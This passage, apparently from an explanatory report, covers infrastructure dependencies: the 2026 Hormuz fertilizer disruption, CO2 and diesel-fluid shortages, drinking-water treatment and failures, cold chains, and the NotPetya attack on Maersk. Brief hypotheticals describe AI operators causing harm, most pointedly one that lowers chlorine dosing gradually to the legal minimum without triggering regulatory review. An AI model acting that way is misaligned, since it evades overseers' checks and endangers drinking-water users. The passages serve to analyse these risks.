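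The OPEC Fund's reprint of that analysis puts the blocked export capacity at about 21 million tonnes of urea and 4 million tonnes of diammonium phosphate, which supplies both nitrogen and phosphorus, a year. Urea is 46% nitrogen, so the lost urea alone would contain 9.7 million tonnes of nitrogen, about 9% of what the world's farmers use. At 35 people fed per tonne of nitrogen, a full year's loss would correspond to food for more than 300 million people.

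By mid-March, exports through the strait had fallen to less than 5% of their earlier volume. Fighting had damaged some Gulf plants, and others had shut down or cut output. Governments hold emergency stocks of oil, but Torero Cullen notes that no coordinated international reserve exists for fertilizer. Food Security Portal reported that the price of urea roughly doubled within weeks. Oxford Economics found that in April, grain was cheaper relative to urea than in any other month since records began in 1960.

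China then worsened the shortage by halting exports of urea and phosphate, which removed another 5–7 million tonnes of urea from the world market, according to RANE's *Assessing the Iran War's Impact on Global Fertilizer Supplies* (2026). Such bans keep prices down for farmers at home by taking supply away from everyone else, according to Food Security Portal. Subsidies have a similar but milder effect, because they let farmers keep buying, which raises the price for others. Both are logical links, like the gas contracts in Texas.

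The closure also affected phosphate fertilizer production, which depends on sulfur. Oil refineries and gas plants remove sulfur from their fuel and sell it to phosphate producers, who turn it into sulfuric acid to dissolve phosphate rock. IFPRI, a food policy research institute, reports that 40–45% of the world's sulfur exports normally come from the affected region and that Saudi Arabia supplies about 20% of the world's phosphate. A fertilizer company on another continent could therefore run short of sulfur when Gulf shipments stopped, even if it had its own phosphate mine.

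Other routes replaced only part of the lost trade. Two large Saudi companies sent some cargoes through Red Sea ports, but supply from Saudi Arabia still fell by half, according to IENE's *Strait of Hormuz Crisis Triggers Global Fertilizer Supply Shock* (2026). World fertilizer trade in the first four months of 2026 was 20–25% lower than a year earlier, according to an FAO figure cited in Syngenta's *Global Food Supplies Ample, but Risks Growing*.

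The United States and Iran signed an interim agreement on 17 June. The next day 25 ships crossed the Strait of Hormuz, the most since April but below the pre-war average of about 120 (MarineLink, *Oil Shipments Through Hormuz Pick Up on Back End of Ceasefire*, 2026). Fertilizer shipments also began to pick up (Maritime Logistics Professional, *Fertilizer Exports Ramp Up Through Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). But by 10 July tanker traffic was plunging again (Nurmamat, *Tanker transit through Strait of Hormuz plunges as US-Iran ceasefire fractures*, 2026).

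Nitrogen prices fell nonetheless. Urea prices had already eased in May, when China announced that it would lift its export ban and the northern spring season ended. By 18 September, nitrogen markets were returning to pre-war levels, though phosphate remained expensive and sulfur had become a major bottleneck, according to IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026). But Middle Eastern fertilizer exports were still down by about 70%, according to Rahman's *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies* (2026).

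### What absorbed the shock

In April, FAO warned in *Protracted Strait of Hormuz crisis could turn into global agrifood catastrophe* (2026) of a dangerous rise in food prices later in the year. The rise was modest. On 4 December FAO reported that its world food price index was 5.4% higher than a year before. It forecast a 2026 cereal harvest of 3,000 million tonnes, 1.7% less than in 2025. In late May, when the strait had been closed for three months, it had forecast 2,982 million tonnes, according to MercoPress' *FAO expects world cereal output and trade projected to decline* (2026). FAO (2026) also expected the world's cereal stocks to grow by 1.8% by the end of the 2026/27 season.

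Farmers absorbed part of the shock by paying more for fertilizer. *Survey shows urea prices dropping* (Hightower, 2026) reports that many American maize and rice growers had already bought urea at the higher price by the time it fell. These growers still had fertilizer for the crop. FAO estimated in the spring that cereal producers could lose up to 5% of their income in 2026. A farmer can survive one such year by borrowing or putting off a new tractor, but a second is harder to finance.

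Other exporters filled only some of the gap. China and the United States exported more nitrogen fertilizer in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Kpler Analyst Puts September Middle East Fertilizer Export Drop at 70%-75%* (2026). China had halted urea exports, but it also exports other nitrogen products, such as ammonium sulfate. FAO still expects the world to produce less nitrogen fertilizer in 2026 than in 2025.

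Some farmers needed less fertilizer. Torero Cullen described many moving land from maize and wheat to soybeans, which get their nitrogen from the air. In Brazil, farmers replaced one phosphate fertilizer with another and imported a record 1.7 million tonnes of the substitute by September, according to *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #34* (2026) from IFDC, a soil and fertilizer research organisation. Nitrogen left in the soil probably also reduced the effect of any cuts, especially on fields that usually get more than they need.

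Nobody can say how much each of these contributed, because we can't observe how 2026 would have gone with the strait open. Weather also affected the harvest. The growth in world stocks is less reassuring than it sounds, because fighting around the Black Sea left wheat piling up in Russia and Ukraine, where importing countries could not get it. Still, the figure of 35 people per tonne would be a poor forecast. The world lost access to a large part of the Gulf's nitrogen for most of a year, yet the cereal harvest fell only slightly, by far less than 9%.

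### What may still reach the 2027 harvest

Fertilizer prices fell partly because buyers put off purchases. FAO raised concerns about these delays in Europe and North America, where farmers will still need nitrogen before the next crop starts to grow. If many farmers buy at the same time in early 2027, prices could rise again when there is least time to find other supplies.

Urea supply was tight in October. India sought 1.7 million tonnes in its latest import tender but secured only 410,000. Its rules required other suppliers to match the lowest offers, about $352 and $356 a tonne, and they would not. IFDC expected supply to stay tight for the rest of the year.

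China announced two more rounds of urea exports in late September and early October, which traders estimated at 1.5–2 million tonnes each. Prices fell on the news, even though the authorities had not confirmed the volumes or set clear shipping dates. China had gained considerable leverage over the market because it held spare supply that others needed before planting, although it did not control the strait or any of the Gulf's plants.

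A phosphate shortage may take longer to affect harvests. Many soils hold enough phosphorus from earlier years for a farmer to skip a season with little loss, but each skipped season depletes that supply. IFDC found in October that phosphate producers worldwide were still struggling to get sulfur at a price they could afford and had kept their production cuts in place.

Farmers had begun planning for 2027 by December, and FAO reported that fertilizer and fuel costs were limiting those plans in several major producing countries. South Africa might plant about 10% less maize, but prospects were good in Argentina and Brazil. World rice production was already expected to fall for the first time in four seasons because of farmers' thin profits and bad weather.

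The weather may affect the 2027 harvest as much as the fertilizer disruptions in the Strait of Hormuz. An El Niño was under way, and US forecasters put the chance of a historically strong one at 83%, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026). El Niño is a warming of the Pacific that brings drought to some farming regions and floods to others. If the harvest is poor, it will be hard to tell how much of the loss came from the missing fertilizer.

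The strait was still almost closed. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reported on 3 December that ships broadcasting their position were crossing at 6% of the pre-war rate of about 138 a day, or about eight a day. The true number was probably higher, because some crews had switched off their transponders earlier in the war to hide their movements.

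### Carbon dioxide and diesel exhaust fluid

Ammonia plants also supply goods unrelated to farming, and some of these run out much faster than fertilizer. Britain learned this in September 2021, when natural gas prices soared and CF Industries, an American fertilizer company, stopped production at its two British plants. Together they supplied about 60% of the country's commercial carbon dioxide.

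Fertilizer companies produce carbon dioxide as a byproduct of purifying hydrogen, and may earn little from it. Slaughterhouses use it to stun pigs and poultry. Food companies pack meat and salad in it to slow spoilage, and turn it into dry ice to keep deliveries cold. Meat processors said they had five to 15 days' supply. Without it, pigs would have had to stay on farms that had no room for them, even though the country had plenty of animals, workers and electricity.

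Within a week the government agreed to cover the running costs of one plant, at Billingham in northern England, for three weeks. Carbon dioxide users then agreed to pay much more for the gas to keep the plant running. CF Industries had shut its plants because the natural gas they used cost more than the ammonia was worth. An AI operator told to schedule production by the margin on ammonia would have made the same choice, and would have had no reason to consider the slaughterhouses unless its instructions included them. CF Industries later closed both ammonia units permanently.

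A few weeks after the British shortage, South Korea nearly ran out of the solution of urea in water that keeps its trucks running. Modern diesel engines inject this fluid into their exhaust, where the urea breaks down into ammonia, which turns nitrogen oxides, a harmful pollutant, into nitrogen and water. To enforce the pollution rules, manufacturers build the engines so that once the fluid runs out, they will not restart or will run only at low power. About two million South Korean diesel vehicles, many of them freight trucks, needed the fluid.

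South Korea's last urea producer closed in 2011 because imports were cheaper, and by 2021 the country bought about 97% of its industrial urea from China. That October, with coal scarce and fertilizer prices rising, China began requiring inspections of urea exports, which held up shipments. In South Korea, the price of diesel exhaust fluid, which is made from urea, rose as much as tenfold. The government rationed sales and sent a military aircraft to Australia for 27,000 litres, a tiny amount for two million vehicles. The shortage eased after China released about 18,700 tonnes of urea that Korean companies had already ordered.

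## Drinking water and sewage treatment

Ammonia plants also sell carbon dioxide to water companies, which use it to adjust the acidity of drinking water. Water companies depend on deliveries of many such chemicals. Unlike fertilizer companies, they cannot stockpile months of their product. Most towns store roughly a day's supply of treated water, so treatment plants have to run almost all the time.

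Unlike a blackout, a failure in water treatment can also go unnoticed. Water with too little chlorine looks the same as safe water, and people may not fall ill until days or weeks after they drink it.

### From the river to the tap and back

River water carries fine mud and microbes that would take too long to settle by themselves. The particles repel one another because they have the same electrical charge. A coagulant, usually a salt of aluminium or iron, neutralises the charge so that the particles stick together, and gentle stirring gathers them into clumps that sink in a settling tank. Sand filters catch most of the rest. The plant then adds chlorine and holds the water in a covered tank called a clearwell while the chlorine kills microbes. Pumps lift the water to reservoirs and towers, and it runs down to people's homes.

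Sewage mostly flows downhill, and pumps lift it where the land is flat or rises. At the sewage works, solids settle out, and bacteria eat much of the remaining waste in tanks where blowers supply air. The bacteria then settle out too, and many works disinfect the water before releasing it into a river, which may supply the next town's drinking water.

| Step | What sensors measure | What the control system adjusts | Harm if it is wrong |
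|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | River level, flow, cloudiness | Pumps and gates | The plant runs short or takes in polluted water |
| Coagulation and settling | Cloudiness, acidity, flow | Coagulant dose | Particles and microbes reach the filters, or clog them |
| Filtration | Cloudiness after each filter, pressure drop across it | Flow, timing of cleaning | Parasites that resist chlorine get through |
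| Disinfection | Remaining chlorine, flow, temperature, acidity | Chlorine dose | Live microbes reach the tap, or harmful byproducts form |
| Pumping and storage | Pressure, tank depth | Pumps and valves | Taps run dry and dirty water enters the pipes |
| Sewage pumping | Depth in the collecting pit | Pumps | Sewage backs up into homes or spills into rivers |
| Sewage treatment | Dissolved oxygen, flow | Air blowers, return of settled bacteria | The bacteria die and the works releases polluted water |

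Coagulation is hard to automate because the right dose changes with the river water, and too much coagulant can work as badly as too little. Problems with water quality at the Pembury works in south-east England cut off supplies in and around Tunbridge Wells on 29 November 2025. The outage and the boil-water notice that followed affected up to 60,170 people, according to the Drinking Water Inspectorate's *South East Water, Tunbridge Wells investigation conclusion*. The inspectorate, which regulates drinking water quality in England and Wales, blamed long-standing weaknesses in how South East Water ran, monitored and maintained the plant, and ruled out unusual river water as the cause. The company disputes that account, but its chief executive said a backup form of coagulation costing about £20,000 would probably have prevented the outage, which cost the company around £30 million, according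 to Mitchell's *South East Water Pembury failure cost £30m*.

A sewage works cannot stop for repairs as easily as a drinking water plant can, because sewage keeps arriving as long as people have water to flush. If the pumps fail, the pipes and pits fill and then overflow.

### How much chlorine is enough

Chlorine needs time to kill microbes, so a plant has to control both how much it adds and how long the water stays in contact with it. EPA's *Disinfection Profiling and Benchmarking* (2022), a manual from the US Environmental Protection Agency, multiplies the two:

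CT = C × T

C is the concentration of chlorine still in the water when it leaves the contact tank, in milligrams per litre, and T is the contact time in minutes. Water that holds 1 mg/L for 30 minutes has a CT of 30 mg·min/L.

The contact time depends on the flow:

T = (volume of water in the tank ÷ flow) × baffling factor

The baffling factor allows for water that takes a short cut across the tank. Suppose the tank holds 300,000 litres, the flow is 5,000 litres a minute and the factor is 0.5. The contact time is then 30 minutes. If the pumps speed up to 7,500 litres a minute and the chlorine concentration stays the same, the contact time falls to 20 minutes and CT falls by a third. An AI operator that runs the pumps harder at night to use cheap electricity would therefore weaken the disinfection unless the plant raised the chlorine dose.

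American plants that use river or lake water must remove or kill 99.9% of *Giardia*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea. Regulators usually credit a plant that settles and filters its water with most of that reduction, so the chlorine must kill 68.4% of the parasites that get past the filters. The Government of Canada's *Guidelines for Canadian Drinking Water Quality* list the CT needed for this, and the table shows the figures for water with 1 mg/L of chlorine. A higher pH means less acidic water.

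| Water temperature | pH 7 | pH 8 | pH 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5°C | 35 | 51 | 73 |
| 10°C | 19 | 27 | 39 |
| 20°C | 9 | 14 | 20 |

A CT (chlorine concentration multiplied by contact time) of 30 mg·min/L is enough at 10°C and pH 7 but not at pH 9, and near freezing it is too low at either pH. Cold slows the reaction, and at higher pH more of the chlorine turns into a form that kills microbes poorly. A faulty thermometer or pH meter could therefore lead a plant to send out poorly disinfected water even if its chlorine reading was correct.

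These figures also depend on the filters working. If the filters removed no parasites, the plant would need a CT of 112 at 10°C and pH 7, and a CT of 30 would kill only about 84% of them.

Adding a lot of extra chlorine is also unsafe, because it reacts with traces of plant matter to form byproducts that may harm people who drink them for years. US rules cap one group of these, the trihalomethanes, at an average of 0.08 mg/L. A plant that wants to reduce byproducts by changing its disinfectant, its treatment process or the point where it adds the chemical must first notify the state and show how much protection it would lose. Everyday dose changes don't require this unless the state adds them to the rule. An AI operator could therefore lower the dose gradually to the legal minimum without triggering a review.

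### Why pressure matters as much as treatment

Water mains have cracks and loose joints. Normally the pressure inside pushes clean water out through them, but when the pressure drops, dirty water can get in from the surrounding soil, sometimes from a leaking sewer. A sudden drop can also suck water into the main from a garden hose or a factory tank. Either can contaminate the water, however well the plant treated it. According to the Virginia Department of Health, the state requires at least 20 pounds per square inch at every customer's connection, enough to push water about 14 metres up a pipe.

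Old pipes make this worse. Jackson, the capital of Mississippi, had more than 7,300 water main breaks from 2017 to 2021, or 55 a year for every 100 miles of pipe. The industry benchmark is no more than 15. These figures come from the EPA Office of Inspector General's *State Program Deficiencies and Inadequate EPA Oversight…* (2024). One main broke in 2016 and leaked four to five million gallons a day for years. Between 2016 and 2020, the city's customers received over 750 boil-water notices.

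An automatic shutdown protects people less reliably at a waterworks than at an ammonia plant. If the chlorine fails, stopping the pumps keeps bad water out of the mains, and the town can use the water in its tanks for a while. Once the tanks are low, the shutdown starts to let contamination in, because the pressure in the mains falls. At some point it becomes safer to pump imperfect water and tell people to boil it. South East Water restarted the Pembury works on 3 December, which cut the number of customers without water from 26,000 to 6,500 (South East Water, *Water supply interruptions in December 2025 and January 2026*). Residents had to boil the water until about 12 December (Lepone, 2025, *Tunbridge Wells water safe again following outage uproar*). An AI operator with a simple rule never to send out substandard water would have kept the works shut, even though water that is unfit to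 drink can still flush toilets and supply fire hydrants.

### Electricity, chemicals and staff

Water companies need electricity for their pumps, and their suppliers need it to make chlorine. Manufacturers pass a current through salt water:

2NaCl + 2H2O → Cl2 + 2NaOH + H2

Treatment plants also use sodium hydroxide (NaOH), or lye, to make water less acidic. The United States makes almost all its own chlorine. In 2019 it had 49 production sites, 16 of them on the Gulf Coast. The storm that blacked out Texas in February 2021 temporarily shut down about 28% of the country's chlorine production capacity, according to EPA's *Understanding Water Treatment Chemical Supply Chains and the Risk of Disruptions* (2022).

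Equipment then failed at several other chlorine plants, and some companies cut production permanently. Utilities in 12 states reported reduced deliveries of chlorine or bleach that year. Drinking water companies in those states warned that they would have to issue boil-water notices or shut down if they could not get enough. Water disinfection uses only about 9% of American chlorine, while about 75% goes into plastics and other chemicals. Chlorine manufacturers also use much of their own output. As with carbon dioxide in Britain, suppliers had little commercial reason to serve the most essential customers first.

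During an earlier chlorine shortage in 1974, when some cities stopped chlorinating their sewage, Congress gave utilities the right to ask the government for priority in getting treatment chemicals. No utility used that right until June 2021, and 28 applications followed by April 2022. The EPA granted no formal priority, but its staff helped applicants find other suppliers, and manufacturers agreed to supply water systems first.

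The chlorine shortage spread to coagulants. American companies make ferric chloride, a common coagulant, from chlorine, scrap iron and the acid left over from cleaning steel, so it ran short in 2021, when chlorine and steel production were both down. Making aluminium sulfate, another coagulant, requires imported bauxite, sodium hydroxide and sulfuric acid, and phosphate fertilizer producers have struggled to make that acid since the Strait of Hormuz closed.

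Trains and lorries have to deliver these chemicals. In September 2022, American rail companies began to refuse hazardous cargo because they expected a strike. EPA judged that chlorine would have run short within ten days, but the railways and unions reached a deal first. Few lorry drivers hold the licence to carry such chemicals. A utility that runs out of one disinfectant cannot simply switch to another, because the change usually needs pilot tests, new equipment and a revised permit. CISA (2022) estimated that switching takes from a month to over a year, or a few days for utilities that have prepared.

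Sensors can measure chlorine and cloudiness every few seconds, but they do not show whether the bacteria in a sample are alive. A laboratory has to grow the bacteria to find out, which takes about a day. Utilities therefore keep boil-water notices in place after the pressure returns, until the samples come back clean. They also need trained people to take the samples and repair the machinery. *EPA watchdog lays out blame in Jackson, Miss., water crisis* (Willson, 2024) reports that Jackson's main plant had too few staff and that some were unqualified.

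### Richmond and Jackson

At about 5:45 a.m. on 6 January 2025, a winter storm cut the power to the water plant in Richmond, Virginia. The power was out for about an hour and 20 minutes, but the city did not have safe tap water again until 11 January. The disruption affected about 230,000 residents, according to WSLS's *‘Completely avoidable’* (2025).

The Virginia Department of Health's *Comprehensive Waterworks Evaluation and Cost Estimate* (2025) traces how the plant flooded. The plant had two power lines but ran on only one in winter to save money, and the switch that should have connected the other failed. The pumps stopped, but water kept running through the filters into the clearwell. The clearwell had no overflow pipe, so it flooded the underground rooms that held the pumps and electrical equipment.

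The filter valves should have closed on battery power as soon as the power failed, but the batteries were dead, and the flood then made it impossible to close the valves by hand. The diesel generators needed someone to start them, and no qualified electrician was on the night shift. The generators also fed the plant through the switchgear that had failed. The control system showed false readings until midnight.

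Those batteries, like the backup probes at Taum Sauk, the Missouri reservoir that overflowed in 2005, were the last protection if everything else failed, and staff could run the plant for years without them. Operators knew that the batteries did not work. Maintenance-planning software might not have caught the problem, because nobody had put the batteries on the maintenance schedule.

The Virginia Department of Health partly blamed too much reliance on manual work and told the city to automate more. But the department's rules also require that staff be able to run pumps and chemical feeders by hand, without the control system. A plant needs automatic equipment to act in the first few minutes, when the right person may not be there, and people who can take over if that equipment fails. This human backup weakens if staff lose the skill to run the plant themselves.

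The water crisis in Jackson, Mississippi, built up over years. In February 2021, a freeze burst pipes and left tens of thousands of customers without safe water for several weeks. In August 2022, floodwater from record rain stopped the main treatment plant from producing drinkable water, and around 150,000 people had no water. The problems lasted for weeks, AP reported. The state had inspected the system repeatedly without forcing repairs. Federal officials did not grasp how bad it was until their inspectors visited in 2020 and saw T-shirts on sale that joked about the boil-water notices. A court put an outside manager in charge in November 2022, and Congress provided $600 million. In February 2024, the manager was still working on the causes of the crisis, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General.

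### A wrong number at Oldsmar

The best-known scare about computer control of water happened in Oldsmar, Florida, on 5 February 2021. An employee saw the sodium hydroxide setting on the control screen jump from 100 parts per million to 11,000, and changed it back. The local sheriff described the incident as an outsider's attempt to do harm, and officials cited it for years as a reason to spend more on cybersecurity.

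Later statements cast doubt on whether the plant was hacked. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reports that the FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion, and that the former city manager said the employee who caught the change had probably made it by accident. The water industry's information-sharing centre had suggested early on that someone might have meant to type 110 or 111 and left in the extra zeros. The sheriff's office said the case was still open.

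If the Oldsmar incident was a mistake by an employee, it is more relevant to AI operators than to hackers, because an authorized user sent a valid command with a harmful value. City officials said that alarms would have detected the change in acidity and that the water would have taken more than a day to reach anyone (KPBS, 2021). Both safeguards relied on people to respond. Software that refused any value outside a set range, like the check that Joo and Kim placed between their agents and an air dryer, would have blocked the command regardless of who sent it. A dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount would also have prevented harm.

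### What keeps failures small

Water supply is much more local than electricity. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, and Mississippi alone has 59 that serve more than 10,000 people. Most systems have their own source, plant and pipes, so the flood in Richmond's pump rooms could not disrupt Seattle's supply the way a fault can spread across a power grid. But a shared cause can still affect many utilities at once. The chlorine shortage of 2021 affected utilities from Alaska to Florida, and a software error could be as widespread if many utilities used the same AI operator.

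Boil-water notices prevent a great deal of illness with little effort. In October 2026 a fault at one of Atlanta's treatment plants led the city to issue a notice covering parts of the city and three of its neighbours. Residents who had lost water or pressure were to boil their water for a minute (Williams, 2026, *Boil-water advisory issued for Southwest Atlanta and 3 other cities*). The city lifted most of the notice within about two days (WSB-TV, 2026, *Boil water advisory impacting multiple metro Atlanta communities lifted*). But a notice only works if the utility knows something is wrong, and people need electricity or gas to follow it. In Texas in 2021, millions of people had no power when the authorities told them to boil their water. Boiling also does not make water safe if it contains lead or too much of a treatment chemical.

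Bottled water can meet a city's drinking needs but little else. Richmond's 230,000 residents would need 690 tonnes a day at three litres each, or about 28 full lorries. Replacing all the water they use at home, at 150 litres each, would take nearly 1,400 lorries a day. A country can find 28 lorries for one city, but if 100 cities of that size lost their water at once, drinking water alone would take 2,800 lorries a day, all of them needing fuel, drivers and a source of clean water.

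## Refrigeration and the transport of food and medicines

Lorries carry a city's food and medicines, and the same lorries would bring bottled water in an emergency. Much of the food and medicine has to stay cold from the producer to the shop. Without refrigeration, some goods spoil, a few of them within hours, but rice, flour and tinned food are unaffected. A transport failure stops deliveries of all goods, even when the warehouses are full of edible food.

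### How a refrigeration plant moves heat

A refrigeration plant takes heat from a cold room and releases it outdoors. It does this with a refrigerant, a fluid that boils at a low temperature. In a large frozen store the fluid goes round a closed loop:

1. Liquid refrigerant enters pipes inside the store at low pressure. It boils at about −30°C and absorbs heat from the air that fans blow over the pipes.
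2. A compressor, driven by an electric motor, squeezes the vapour, which raises its pressure and temperature.
3. The vapour flows through pipes outdoors. It is now hotter than the outside air, so it loses heat and turns back into liquid.
4. The liquid passes through a narrow valve to the low-pressure side. Some of it boils at once, which chills the rest.

A thermometer in the store tells the control system when to run the compressors harder. Engineers rate the plant by the heat it removes for each unit of work it uses, a ratio they call the coefficient of performance (COP). Physics limits it to

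COP = T_cold ÷ (T_hot − T_cold)

where the temperatures are those at which the refrigerant boils and condenses, in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). For a refrigerant that boils at −30°C and condenses at 35°C, the limit is 243 ÷ 65, or about 3.7. If a real plant achieves roughly half of that, it needs a little over 50 kilowatts (kW) of electricity to remove 100 kW of heat. A chilled room at a few degrees above freezing needs less, because the refrigerant can boil at about −5°C, where the limit is 6.7. In a heatwave the refrigerant may have to condense at 45°C. The frozen store's compressors then need about 15% more electricity to remove the same heat, often on the days when the grid has least to spare.

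Most large cold stores for food use ammonia as the refrigerant. Boiling a kilogram of it absorbs about 1,370 kilojoules, around six times as much as the synthetic refrigerant once standard in car air conditioners. A refrigeration system reuses its ammonia for years, so a fertilizer shortage hardly affects it. But ammonia is poisonous, and a leak can injure workers and neighbours. Gas detectors sound an alarm and start the ventilation, and a separate pressure switch stops the compressor if the pressure gets too high. Engineers can set this switch cautiously, as they can at a fertilizer plant, because a full store stays cold for many hours after the compressor stops.

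### How fast the cold runs out

Suppose, with invented figures, that a store holds 1,000 tonnes of frozen food, that each kilogram takes 1.9 kJ to warm by one kelvin (K), and that 100 kW of heat enters through the walls and doors. A kilowatt is a kilojoule per second. For a rise of 5 K:

heat = 1,000,000 kg × 1.9 kJ/kg·K × 5 K = 9,500,000 kJ

time = 9,500,000 kJ ÷ 100 kW = 95,000 seconds, or about 26 hours

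A store that starts at −23°C would reach −18°C, the usual limit for frozen food, about a day after its compressors stopped. Staff can extend this time by lowering the temperature setting before a storm. An operator, human or AI, can also save money without breaking any rule by letting the store warm to −19°C while electricity is expensive, but staff may not notice that this leaves only about five hours before the store reaches the limit if the compressors stop.

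The calculation gives an average, but pallets near the door warm first. A half-empty store warms twice as fast if the same heat comes in. Melting takes far more heat than warming. Food that is 70% water needs about 230 kJ per kilogram to thaw, so at 100 kW the whole store would take nearly four weeks to melt. The middle of the stack could still be frozen long after the outer pallets had become unsafe.

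When cooling stops, food warms faster the closer it is to the customer. A lorry with 20 tonnes of frozen food and 3 kW of heat coming in would warm by 5 K in about 18 hours. An open shop cabinet with 100 kg of chilled food and 1 kW coming in would warm by the same amount in half an hour, so shop staff pull covers over their cabinets when the power fails. A lorry's cooling unit can usually keep a cold load cold but has too little power to chill a warm one, so warehouse staff cool the trailer first and load it from a chilled bay.

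A single temperature reading on arrival can miss a failure. If a load thaws on the road and freezes again, the thermometer still shows −18°C and the food looks much the same. Careful companies therefore send a recorder with the load to log the temperature throughout the journey. Many vaccine vials carry a label that darkens permanently as heat exposure accumulates, so a nurse can check a vial's past exposure without any electronics.

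### Which goods need cold

| Goods | Usual storage | Without refrigeration |
|---|---|---|
| Most vaccines | 2–8°C | Lose strength with no visible change |
| Insulin | 2–8°C until first use | Typically keeps about four weeks at room temperature |
| Fresh meat | 0–4°C | Can become unsafe within hours in a warm room |
| Fresh milk | Below about 5°C | Spoils within a day or so in warm weather |
| Leafy vegetables, berries | Just above freezing | Wilt or rot within days |
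| Grain, pulses | Dry, any moderate temperature | Keep for a year or more |
| Vegetable oil, sugar, tinned food | Room temperature | Keep for months or years |

Storing medicines too cold can do as much damage as storing them too warm. Freezing ruins insulin and many vaccines, so a refrigerator set to −4°C instead of 4°C could destroy a pharmacy's stock without any equipment failing. A few vaccines need deep cold and travel in dry ice, whose supply partly depends on ammonia plants.

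Cereals, pulses, sugar and vegetable oil, which keep without refrigeration, supply more than half of the calories people eat worldwide. A long loss of refrigeration alone would make diets poorer and food poisoning more common, but most of those calories would still be available. Medicines are harder to replace. A person with type 1 diabetes can die within days or weeks without insulin. A power cut of a few days at home won't necessarily spoil a vial of insulin, but wholesalers and pharmacies hold their stock for longer than four weeks, so they need working refrigerators.

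Much of the world already lacks enough refrigeration. Only 45% of the food that needed refrigeration in 2017 received it, according to Down To Earth's *Sustainable cold chains can address climate, food crises*. A lack of cold chains, meaning unbroken refrigeration from producer to customer, caused the loss of 526 million tonnes of food that year, or 12% of world production, which could have fed a billion people, according to *Sustainable Cold Chains* from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). UNEP and FAO's *Sustainable Food Cold Chains* takes the loss figure from the International Institute of Refrigeration.

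The 526 million tonnes of food lost a year would give a billion people about 1.4 kg each a day, a normal weight of food. But this comparison overstates how many people the lost food could feed, because the foods that need cold are mostly watery, such as milk, fruit and vegetables, and hold far fewer calories per kilogram than grain. Equipment alone would also not recover all of the loss. Developing countries could save 144 million tonnes a year if their food cold chains matched those of rich countries, according to Cool Coalition's *Amid food and climate crises, investing in sustainable food cold chains crucial* (2022).

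These figures are for places that never had enough refrigeration, where people buy from daily markets, slaughter animals on the day of sale, and dry, salt or ferment what they cannot eat fresh. People in a city that has relied on refrigerators for generations have few of these habits, so a sudden failure there could spoil a larger share of the city's fresh food.

### One order from forecast to shelf

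Suppose a supermarket in New Jersey sells frozen prawns from Ecuador. Every night its software, which in some chains now includes AI, forecasts sales and calculates an order:

order = expected sales for three days + safety stock − stock in the shop − stock on its way

If a shop sells 40 bags a day, an order to cover three days' sales plus a safety stock of 30, with 70 bags in the shop and 40 on the way, is 120 + 30 − 70 − 40 = 40 bags. If the stock record wrongly shows 110 bags in the shop, the order is zero. The software can then keep ordering nothing even when the shelf is empty, because the error is in the measurement, as it was at the Taum Sauk reservoir.

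The order goes to a wholesaler's warehouse, where software has assigned each pallet to whichever slot was free. Its database is often the only complete record of where things are, and without it staff would have to search thousands of pallets in a freezer where nobody can stay for long. The software directs a worker to the right slot, assigns the bags to a lorry and plans a route around delivery times and the hours that drivers may legally work.

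The warehouse had ordered its prawns weeks earlier. They crossed the sea in a refrigerated container that ran on the ship's electricity and then on the port's. The importer sent the paperwork ahead, and customs officers either cleared the container or held it for inspection. The terminal's software recorded where the container stood in the stack, whether customs had cleared it and who could collect it. At the gate, a clerk or camera checked the lorry against that record before the container could leave.

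Ships and lorries find their position from navigation satellites, and many mobile phone networks use the satellites' clocks to synchronise their transmitters. Good local clocks can keep a network synchronised during a short loss of the signal. Ships also have other ways to navigate, but Fortune's *Global Shipping Giant Maersk Is Reeling From the Ransomware Fallout* (2017), a Reuters report, quotes David Last, a former president of Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation, as saying that captains without GPS have to slow down and miss their slots in port.

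The lorry needs diesel for its engine and usually for the trailer's cooling unit. Recent models also need diesel exhaust fluid. To take card payments, the shop needs electricity, a data connection and a working bank computer, though it can take cash if its customers carry any.

A fault in any of these programs can hold up the prawns even when they, the lorry and the driver are all at the port. The driver does not know which of several thousand identical containers to collect, and the clerk has no proof that customs has cleared it. If they guessed, they could send insulin to the wrong city or release food that an inspector meant to test. So the lorry and the container of frozen food wait, and the container either uses up fuel to stay cold or warms.

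### Lorries at a dead gate

Drivers in New Jersey met this problem on 27 June 2017. NotPetya, a malicious program, had spread from Ukrainian tax software to companies around the world, including Maersk, the largest container shipping line. Maersk (2017) told investors that the program made applications and data unavailable, mainly in Maersk's container businesses, and that the company shut down further systems as a precaution. Its ships stayed under full control.

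The trouble that NotPetya caused Maersk was on land. The gate at the company's terminal in Elizabeth went dead and hundreds of lorries queued for miles, according to an excerpt from the journalist Andy Greenberg's account in Longreads (2018). The port authority closed the terminal for the day, and police told the drivers to turn round. NotPetya disrupted 17 of the 76 ports that Maersk managed. Some terminals had to find extra space for export containers because they could not read the bookings, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk*.

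After a cyberattack on the shipping company Maersk in 2017, chief executive Søren Skou said that affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days, but the company's Los Angeles terminal stayed closed until 1 July. *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) reports that staff organised shipments with WhatsApp, Twitter and sticky notes, and that business was back to normal after two weeks. Technicians took ten days to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Chairman Jim Hagemann Snabe said that employees had meanwhile handled 80% of the usual volume by hand, SecurityWeek reported. If they kept that up for all ten days, the company lost the equivalent of two days' cargo.

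Shoppers seem to have noticed little, probably because businesses hold weeks of stock of most goods that travel by container and other shipping lines were still running. Alaska may have come closest to a household shortage. Maersk's terminal in Tacoma, Washington, was a main supply line for milk and groceries to Anchorage, and unloading there slowed severely for two days while dockers did everything on paper.

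### A pipeline that its owner stopped

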